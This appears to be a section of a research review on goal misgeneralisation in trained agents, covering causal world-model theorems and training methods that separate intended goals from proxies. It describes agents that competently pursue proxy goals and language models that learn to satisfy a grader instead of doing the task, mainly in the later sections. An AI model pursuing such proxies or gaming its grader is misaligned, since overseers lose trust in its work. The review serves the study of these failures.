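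1. Someone prevents the pressure from dropping. Sailing is now worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average. The sailor sails, so p must be below one half, but the observer cannot tell how far below.
2. Someone forces a storm instead. Sailing is worth −1, so the sailor stays in port.
3. Someone mixes the two, preventing a pressure drop with probability q and forcing a storm otherwise. Sailing is worth q(1 − 2p) − (1 − q). This rises steadily with q, so there is exactly one value of q at which the best decision switches.
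4. The observer tries many values of q and finds that the sailor switches at 0.526. At that point sailing is worth 0, so 1 − 2p = (1 − q)/q = 0.9, and p is 0.05.

When someone forces a pressure drop, the sailor stays in port. The observer mixes this intervention with forced calm, finds that the sailor's decision switches at q = 0.625, and calculates that the probability of a storm is 0.8. Because 0.8 differs from 0.05, pressure must affect storms.

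If nobody interferes with the pressure, the same method gives a storm probability of 0.2, so pressure must drop on one day in five. These figures match the original barometer example, so the observer has recovered the link between pressure and storms, and all its probabilities, without measuring the weather.

The general proof starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works backwards through their causes. It recovers every variable that influences utility, including those, such as a barometer reading, that matter only because the agent uses them as information.

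### What the theorem assumes

Several conditions have to hold:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. A sailor's choice doesn't change the weather, but an agent in a maze changes its own position with every move. Richens and Everitt expected that the theorem would extend to such cases. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, cite a 2025 paper in which Ceriscioli and Mohan make this extension.
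- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the agent's task easier, because an agent that copes with unknown shifts could also cope with known ones by ignoring the extra information. Any knowledge that known shifts require is therefore also necessary for unknown shifts.
- The utility function is given and does not change.
- No single policy is best whatever the environment is like. If sailing were the best choice in every kind of weather, the sailor's decisions would reveal nothing about storms.

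Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely another variable varies but never the average utility.

### Imperfect agents and imperfect models

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also proved a version for agents whose regret is small but not zero. Suppose the sailor's regret can be as high as 0.05. Near the switching point the two decisions are almost equally good, so the sailor might switch anywhere between q = 0.5 and q = 0.553. The observer's estimate of p, whose true value is 0.05, could then be anything from 0 to about 0.095. With forced pressure drops, the estimate could be anything from 0.76 to 0.84.

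These ranges are far apart, so the observer can still tell that pressure affects storms. If storms followed 7% of pressure drops and 5% of other days, the ranges would overlap and the observer would miss the link. In general, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to regret when regret is small. The reconstructed model may leave out weak causal links, but it never includes false ones.

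Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. They calculated the best decision in each case, rather than training agents, and replaced it with a random one whenever the worse decision stayed within the regret limit. When the limit was 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions before the shift, the reconstruction found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

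A correct causal model is also sufficient for good performance under change, because an agent that has one can calculate the average utility of each decision after any intervention and choose the best. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. The same model works for any objective that depends on the variables it covers, so an agent could learn it while pursuing one goal and use it to pursue another.

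The theorem also limits what training can achieve. A classifier trained on examples of features and labels can learn how often they occur together, but this usually doesn't determine which causes which. The classifier would have to know that to cope with every shift in both. More examples of the same kind won't provide that knowledge, so it has to come from interventions, data gathered in the new conditions or further assumptions. The agent that Déletang and colleagues trained on only two pairings of floor and pill had a similar problem.

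Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct one. The agent need not plan with such a model or store it in a recognisable form. Evidence of whether it does has to come from inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite work on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in its training.

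Low regret under so many interventions is also a demanding requirement. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not cover such agents.

### Agents that achieve many goals

The 2024 theorem fixes the objective and changes the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) fixes the environment and changes the goal. The agent observes the whole state of the environment, can change that state by acting, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and may allow alternatives. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every such goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

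Let P be a transition probability, the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer can estimate P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about transitions if it can pursue long enough goals. The bound is less informative about rare transitions, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the transition's probability.

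The proof again uses the point where a choice switches. Suppose a robot repeatedly pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. The observer offers it two goals for 100 pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot cannot influence the result, so it should commit to whichever is more likely. As the observer raises r from 0, the best choice switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 70. The observer can then infer that the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

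A short-sighted agent, which pursues only goals that it can achieve with its next action, needs to know much less. If pushing is more likely than knocking to open the door, it should push, whether the probabilities are 70% and 20% or 7% and 2%. Richens and colleagues proved that an optimal agent of this kind need not know the transition probabilities, and that its policy puts no useful limits on what they could be.

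They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents did not meet the theorem's assumption, because each one failed completely at some goals. The observer's average error still fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Adapting to a new environment requires causal knowledge that pursuing new goals in the same environment does not. Suppose the state includes air pressure and a barometer reading, and pressure determines the reading at each moment. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of pressure and reading is to follow the present one. It doesn't have to know that pressure determines the reading until someone tampers with the barometer. Success at many goals in one environment is therefore weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success after interventions.

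### A test with swapped doors

These theorems describe what a sufficiently capable agent must know, but trained networks may know much less. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tested networks that predict the next state of an environment from its present state and the agents' actions. In one environment, two agents had to open a red door and then a blue one. An algorithm searched the training data for causal links, and some networks had a mask that gave less weight to inputs without a clear link to the next state. The other networks used all their inputs without this mask.

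In training, an open blue door always meant the red door was open too. Ghosh tested the networks with the blue door open and the red door closed, which the task's rules don't allow. The paper also describes this test as reversing a cue, but the detailed results concern the swapped doors. The paper's overall error figures are hard to reconcile. The best masked network's error was 0.16 times its error in the original room, but among networks trained on almost purely expert behaviour, the error was 2.4 to 6.4 times as large as in the original room.

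No network, with or without the mask, correctly predicted the state of the swapped doors. For the agents' own states, however, the median error was 0.03 with the mask and 2.37 without it. Without the mask, a network's predictions about movement depended on door states that had merely accompanied that movement in training, so the unfamiliar combination spoiled its predictions about the agents.

Ghosh also varied the amount of random behaviour in the training data by replacing a share of the experts' actions with random ones, which is a form of intervention. With more random actions, the algorithm recovered the causal links more accurately and the networks made better predictions about agents that behaved in unfamiliar ways. Across 1,240 networks, the accuracy of the links had a correlation of 0.59 with the quality of these predictions. But the correlation disappeared among networks trained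 with the same share of random actions, and it was just as strong for networks that were never given the links. The correlation was confounded, because random actions had improved both the accuracy of the links and the predictions.

Random actions did not prepare the networks for changes to the room. When Ghosh rotated, mirrored or stretched it, the typical error rose to 1.9 times its original level for networks trained on 1% random actions and 5.3 times for those trained on 99%. The random actions varied what the agents did but not where the walls and doors were. An agent in CoinRun has the same limitation because it cannot move the coin.

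### An accurate model and the wrong goal

Ghosh's networks only make predictions, so a failure on the swapped doors reflects a lack of knowledge. An agent also has a goal, and Richens and Everitt's theorem applies only to goals on which the agent has low regret. An agent that misgeneralises has high regret on the intended goal in new conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to that goal, and the agent may or may not have a causal model.

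The same agent may have low regret on its proxy goal. If its regret stays low under enough interventions, the theorem applies with the proxy as the utility, so the agent must have a causal model of whatever affects the proxy. By the converse, the agent could also use this model to pursue the intended goal well if the model covered the variables that affect that goal. Its failure would then come from pursuing the proxy rather than from a lack of causal knowledge.

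Two sailors could push the mercury in a barometer back up for different reasons. Anna wants to prevent storms and wrongly believes that low readings cause them. Ben knows how pressure, readings and storms are related, but has come to value high readings themselves after years of seeing them accompany calm weather. If storms keep arriving despite the high readings, Anna should eventually stop. Ben has no reason to stop, because he is still getting the readings he values. Teaching them meteorology would correct Anna's mistake but wouldn't change what Ben values.

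An agent with a proxy goal may need to know a little or a lot about the intended goal, depending on how the two are connected. An agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end of a CoinRun level must know about walls and enemies, but it can ignore the coin if the coin doesn't affect whether it gets there. A model that aims for its grader's approval needs to know a good deal about the intended task, because approval usually depends on how well the model does that task.

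Friedl and colleagues formalise how training can fail to determine an agent's goal. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every condition that occurs in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and another, a training method that could produce any agent optimal in the training conditions may produce one that competently pursues the other objective, even if doing so leads to very poor results outside them.

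This result follows almost directly from the definitions and does not show how often such agents would appear. Real training methods are more likely to produce some optimal agents than others. Brown and Young's networks, for example, usually favoured shape over colour. The result does, however, rule out any guarantee based on optimal performance in training alone.

Watching the agent after training doesn't easily settle the matter. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer can infer an agent's model of the world from its policy if they know its goal, or infer its goal if they know its model. An observer who is wrong about the goal will infer the wrong model. Suppose that the sailor in the earlier example assigns −3 to sailing in a storm, but the observer still assumes −1. The sailor now switches at q = 0.789, and the observer concludes that storms occur on 37% of days without a pressure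 drop, although the true figure is 5%.

In 2025 Bellot, Richens and Everitt studied how well an agent's past behaviour can predict its decisions in new conditions when its objective may differ from the intended one. According to Friedl and colleagues, the study considered only objectives that remain correlated with the intended one in the new conditions. Many cases of goal misgeneralisation fall outside that analysis because the new conditions break the correlation.

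## Training methods that separate the intended goal from its proxies

When two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, more training of the same kind can't show an agent which one its designers meant. The designers have to add new information. They can change the training levels, ask an expert about new situations, compare data from several sources, or give reasons for their choices.

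### Levels where the goals conflict

Domain randomisation, the simplest method, varies the training levels at random. Moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun levels helped a great deal, but the share of altered levels an agent needs differs between games. Designers who haven't thought of the proxy may also produce very few levels that test for it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses this problem and tests methods that search for such levels. It calls a level distinguishing if a policy that is best for the proxy goal can fall more than C short of the best return on the intended goal. In the remaining levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. A fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, as are a larger fraction β of the deployment levels. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training stops at a policy whose average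 return is within ε of the best.

The first theorem covers training on a fixed mixture of levels, as in domain randomisation. If α is no larger than ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short on the intended goal. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

The second theorem covers minimax regret training, which aims to minimise a policy's regret in its worst level. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible under any mixture of the levels, including the mixture after deployment.

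Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner has an average return of 0.99, so training can stop there if the average return only has to be within 0.02 of the maximum. But this mouse's regret is 0 in mazes with the cheese in the corner and 1 in the others, so its worst-case regret is 1. To reduce that to 0.02, the mouse has to reach the cheese at least 98% of the time in every maze.

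Current methods approximate the worst case by storing levels with high regret and training on them repeatedly. Suppose the store holds 100 levels, the generator makes 100 new ones at a time, and one in each batch has the cheese away from the corner. If the mouse already solves the ordinary mazes, their regret is near 0 and the unusual ones replace them in the store. After 50 batches, unusual mazes fill half of the store, although they are only 1% of the mazes generated. Once the mouse learns to find the cheese in them, their regret falls and they lose priority.

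The paper tested two methods of this kind in three grid games. Prioritised level replay works roughly like the example. ACCEL also makes random edits to the stored levels, but in the main experiments these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Regret depends on the best possible return in a level, which the researchers either calculated exactly with a search algorithm or estimated from the highest return the agent had achieved there.

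Agents trained with domain randomisation misgeneralised in two of the games, a maze with cheese in the corner and a version of keys and chests, until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from its proxy. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods all worked at 1% in the corner maze, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

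The methods fell short in two ways. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. The distinguishing levels there had ten keys but only three chests, so an agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. Its best past return therefore underestimated the best possible return, which made the estimated regret small. The methods also depended on the generator to produce distinguishing levels. As these levels became rarer, every method except the strongest version of ACCEL eventually failed, and when the generator produced none, the methods had none to store. In a separate experiment, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even without distinguishing levels from the generator, if its edits could create them.

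A regret-based method avoids levels that cannot be solved. In a maze where walls surround the cheese, the agent's return is 0, but so is the best possible return, so its regret is 0 and the method does not select the maze. Searching for levels with low return would be easier, because it requires no estimate of the best possible return, but it could select such mazes, where training is useless.

Designers can use minimax regret training without identifying the proxy, but it requires levels in which the proxy and the intended goal conflict, and a correct reward in those levels.

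### Interventions and competing hypotheses

An agent that learns by imitating an expert can pick up a proxy too. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict most braking from the light. On the road, it brakes only when the light is already on. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from what is in front of the car, such as a pedestrian, and it drives better despite having less information.

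De Haan and colleagues reproduce a similar result that Wang and others had obtained in a realistic driving simulation. A network that received the car's recent path as an extra input predicted the expert's actions on new demonstrations better than a network without it. But when the two networks controlled the car, the one with the extra input drove only 54% as far as the other. It also averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, although the number of collisions varied widely between runs.

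De Haan and colleagues tested a remedy on simpler tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a one-legged robot, and playing three Atari games. In each task, they added the agent's previous action to its observations as a tempting proxy. The remedy has three steps:

1. Train one network to imitate the expert from every possible subset of the variables. A random mask hides some variables on each example, and the network also receives the mask. With n variables, this gives 2ⁿ policies, each corresponding to a hypothesis about what the expert responds to.
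2. Let the network act, and find the situations where different masks lead to the most different actions.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations, and favour the variables that help to predict the answers.

Their measure of disagreement is the average distance between each policy's action probabilities and those of all the policies combined. Suppose that one driving policy decides whether to brake using only the brake light, and another using only whether a pedestrian is present. If the light is on and a pedestrian is present, both policies brake and the disagreement is 0. If the light is on and the road is clear, one brakes and the other doesn't. The combined policy brakes half the time, so each policy's distance from it is log 2, or about 0.69. Asking for the correct action in this second situation would show which policy is right with a single answer.

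When no expert is available, the agent can run the policies and favour the variables whose policies earn the most reward. On the hill and robot tasks, this method identified the correct variables within tens of attempts. It also matched the performance reached without the proxy in two of the Atari games, and improved performance in the third.

Targeted queries to the expert worked on the hill and robot tasks. An established method, which asks the expert about the situations the imitator reaches, needed hundreds of queries on the hill task and tens of thousands on the robot task to get similar results. But targeted queries failed on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with an expert isn't the same as earning reward.

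The remedy needs a list of separate variables. When the researchers mixed the hill task's variables so that each input contained some of the proxy, the result of expert queries fell from −140 to −165. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty numbers have over a billion possible subsets, so the researchers scored each variable separately instead of testing every subset.

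Later methods replace the expert's answers with other information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the proxy is the previous action, so its method is simpler and needs no new interaction with the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the state in which each demonstration begins and use the results to decide which variables to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a variable that influences the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked, which show what they were attending to without anyone having to name it.

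Keeping several hypotheses could also help with learned goals. Designers could train one CoinRun agent that can't see the coin and another that can't see the wall, then compare them in a level with the coin in the middle. A person would need to say which behaviour was intended, but the level wouldn't need a reward. However, all the candidates may be wrong. Someone who listed colour and shape as the possible goals for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents would have missed the separate red and green channels, which explained much of what those agents did.

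### Comparing several sources of data

A proxy may be more reliable in some places than in others. In an example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. What makes an animal a cow is the same in both. If developers shuffle the photographs together, they lose this clue. Invariant risk minimisation keeps the sources separate and looks for a predictor Φ that minimises

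Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

Here R_e is the average error on source e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The slope measures whether multiplying every prediction by a slightly larger or smaller number w would reduce the error on that source. It is zero on every source only if the same w is best for all of them.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1. An image's colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first source and 90% in the second, while its shape agrees 75% of the time in both. If a predictor uses only one feature, the weight that minimises its squared error is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. For colour this weight is 0.6 in the first source and 0.8 in the second, and for shape it is 0.5 in both.

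Ordinary training on the pooled data gives colour a weight of 0.7 and an average error of 0.51, lower than shape's 0.75. But colour's slopes are 2 × 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.14 in the first source and −0.14 in the second, so their squares add up to 0.039, while shape's slopes are both 0. Colour's total error over the two sources is 0.48 lower than shape's, so the penalty makes training prefer shape only if λ is more than about 12.

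Arjovsky and colleagues created the coloured-digit task described earlier, which uses these percentages. With the colours reversed, ordinary training reached 17% accuracy and invariant risk minimisation reached 67%. A network that saw the digits without colour reached 73%.

This success has been hard to repeat. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point in average accuracy. With settings chosen using data from the training sources, invariant risk minimisation averaged 66.0%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) found a similar gap on five of the datasets, with 61.6% for invariant risk minimisation and 63.3% for ordinary training, but warns that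 averages alone can mislead.

On the coloured digits, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings such as λ using data from the test source, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only the training sources, both reached about 52%. Invariant risk minimisation can remove a proxy, but developers who have no data from the new conditions may not be able to find the settings that make it work.

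Most of these datasets are also weak tests of whether a model relies on proxies. In all but the coloured digits, the sources differ in how the images look (cartoons and photographs, for instance), and the researchers doubted that these differences affected the correct labels. Ordinary training may do well on these datasets because no proxy's correlation with the label reverses.

The theoretical results are discouraging too. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a predictor can almost satisfy the penalty and match the ideal predictor on nearly all of the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained predictor on sources far from those in training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the method can miss the stable feature even in very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training. Guo,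 Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that performance can drop sharply when the spurious correlation is strong, which is the usual situation in goal misgeneralisation. If the coin is at the end of every level from every source, the wall is as stable a predictor as the coin, so the penalty doesn't favour the coin over the wall.

### Explanations as a training signal

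An explanation can name the intended feature directly. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents to choose the odd one out from a group of objects. Colour, shape and texture were perfectly confounded during training. Agents without explanations mostly learned to use colour. When agents also had to predict explanations that mentioned a single feature, they followed that feature in more than 85% of tests where the three conflicted. Each condition had only three random seeds. The later imitation experiment by Lampinen and others, with the same confound, gave the same kind of result.

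The reward never favoured one feature over the others, so the explanations must have changed what the networks represented. A network has to detect an object's shape to name it, and the part of the network that chooses actions can then use that information. In Rescorla-Wagner terms, the explanations may work by raising a cue's salience.

Lampinen and colleagues found that giving agents explanations as an extra input didn't help, probably because a network can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. Explanations of what the agent had just done helped much more than true statements about other objects in the room, and irrelevant explanations didn't help at all.

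Explanations also helped agents learn to experiment. In another task, only one of the three features earned reward in each episode, and the agent had to find out which. It had three trials with a wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture, then a final trial worth ten times as much. Agents with explanations learned to use the wand to identify the feature, while agents without them did not learn the task. However, a program that knew the correct answer wrote all the explanations, and the agents needed many repetitions because they were also learning the language.

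### Feedback from language models and people

A language model may be able to spot a confound that designers have overlooked. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this in the maze with cheese near the upper right corner:

1. They trained an agent for two thirds of the planned time and gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 records of its behaviour. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location were confounded.
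2. Following its suggestion, they ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, without training it there.
3. GPT-4 Turbo compared 1,800 pairs of these runs. It tended to favour whichever run came second, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders.
4. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it as the reward for the rest of the training, which took place in the original mazes.

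The researchers acknowledge that continuing to train in the varied mazes would have been simpler, but they wanted a method for cases where designers can't change the training levels or don't have a reward for new ones.

The agent found randomly placed cheese more often than one trained normally for seven of the region sizes tested. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. GPT-4 Turbo had identified the ambiguity, and the reward model might have penalised an agent for ignoring cheese elsewhere, but this didn't help at size 1 because the remaining training included no mazes with cheese outside the corner.

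People's preferences can be as ambiguous as rewards. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward models learned the wrong features even from many comparisons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) address this with ReCouPLe, a method that collects a short reason with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger".

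A language model converts the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and the description of the task into another, θ. A second network converts a record of the robot's behaviour into φ. The reward is the product φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

φ_reason and φ_rest both contribute to the reward. Training requires φ_reason's contribution alone to predict the person's choice, and pushes φ_rest's contribution to be equal for the two behaviours. A looser version only requires φ_reason to make more of a difference than φ_rest, which suits comparisons where the behaviours also differ in other relevant ways.

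In the main experiments, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two, and the test swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct behaviour when it learned from images.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, no reasons | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
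| All four tasks, no reasons | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| All four tasks, with a separate score for the reason | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| All four tasks, ReCouPLe | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Combining the tasks helped a great deal even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in some tasks and the smaller cube was red in others. Adding reasons helped further. When the models learned from positions and other measurements instead of images, the gains were smaller, and on the pull task ReCouPLe did slightly worse than the simpler method of using reasons.

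The mixture of tasks may be essential. ReCouPLe uses a fixed direction for "the cube is larger" but learns where to place behaviours along it. If the larger cube were always red, the network could place behaviours by colour and still satisfy every part of the training objective. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem because their explanations named particular shapes or colours, which varied between episodes. A network can't predict the word "square" from an object's colour if squares come in many colours.

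ReCouPLe doesn't need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for only a quarter of them, accuracy on the pick task after the swap was 78% when the model learned from measurements, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task alone without reasons. But a program supplied the reasons, and they were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. They have tested the method only in simulation.

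### When no training case separates the goals

The methods differ in what designers need to know or have in advance.

| Method | What designers need | If the goals never conflict in training |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | A way to vary the proxy, and correct rewards | No help |
| Minimax regret training | Levels where the goals conflict, and correct rewards | No help, unless edits can create such levels |
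| Masked policies and queries | Separate variables, and an expert or a reward | Helps if someone can create a new case to ask about |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Labelled sources in which the proxy's reliability varies | No help |
| Predicted explanations | Words for the intended feature | Can help if the words vary independently of the proxy |
| Language-model feedback | A written description of the environment and behaviour | No gain in the one experiment |

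Explanations have an advantage because designers may find it easier to describe what they want than to list every proxy an agent might learn. But 85% is well short of certainty, and designers can only measure how well an explanation has worked by testing the agent where the intended goal and a proxy conflict. If they can build such a test and supply the correct reward, they can often train the agent on similar cases too.

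The correct reward is the harder requirement for language models, because when the grader approves bad answers, the reward favours satisfying the grader over doing the task. Minimax regret training would then make the problem worse. A model that did the task properly would have high regret on those cases by the grader's score, so the method would select them and train the model to satisfy the grader. More variety helps only if someone corrects the grading in the cases where the two goals conflict.

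When designers can't create a separating case before deployment, the agent might still ask for help when it meets one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites work by Trinh and others on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and incur a penalty to consult an expert. This requires the agent to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters. A CoinRun agent that has learned to run right may not detect anything unusual about a level with the coin in the middle, because it has seen coins, walls and enemies many times.
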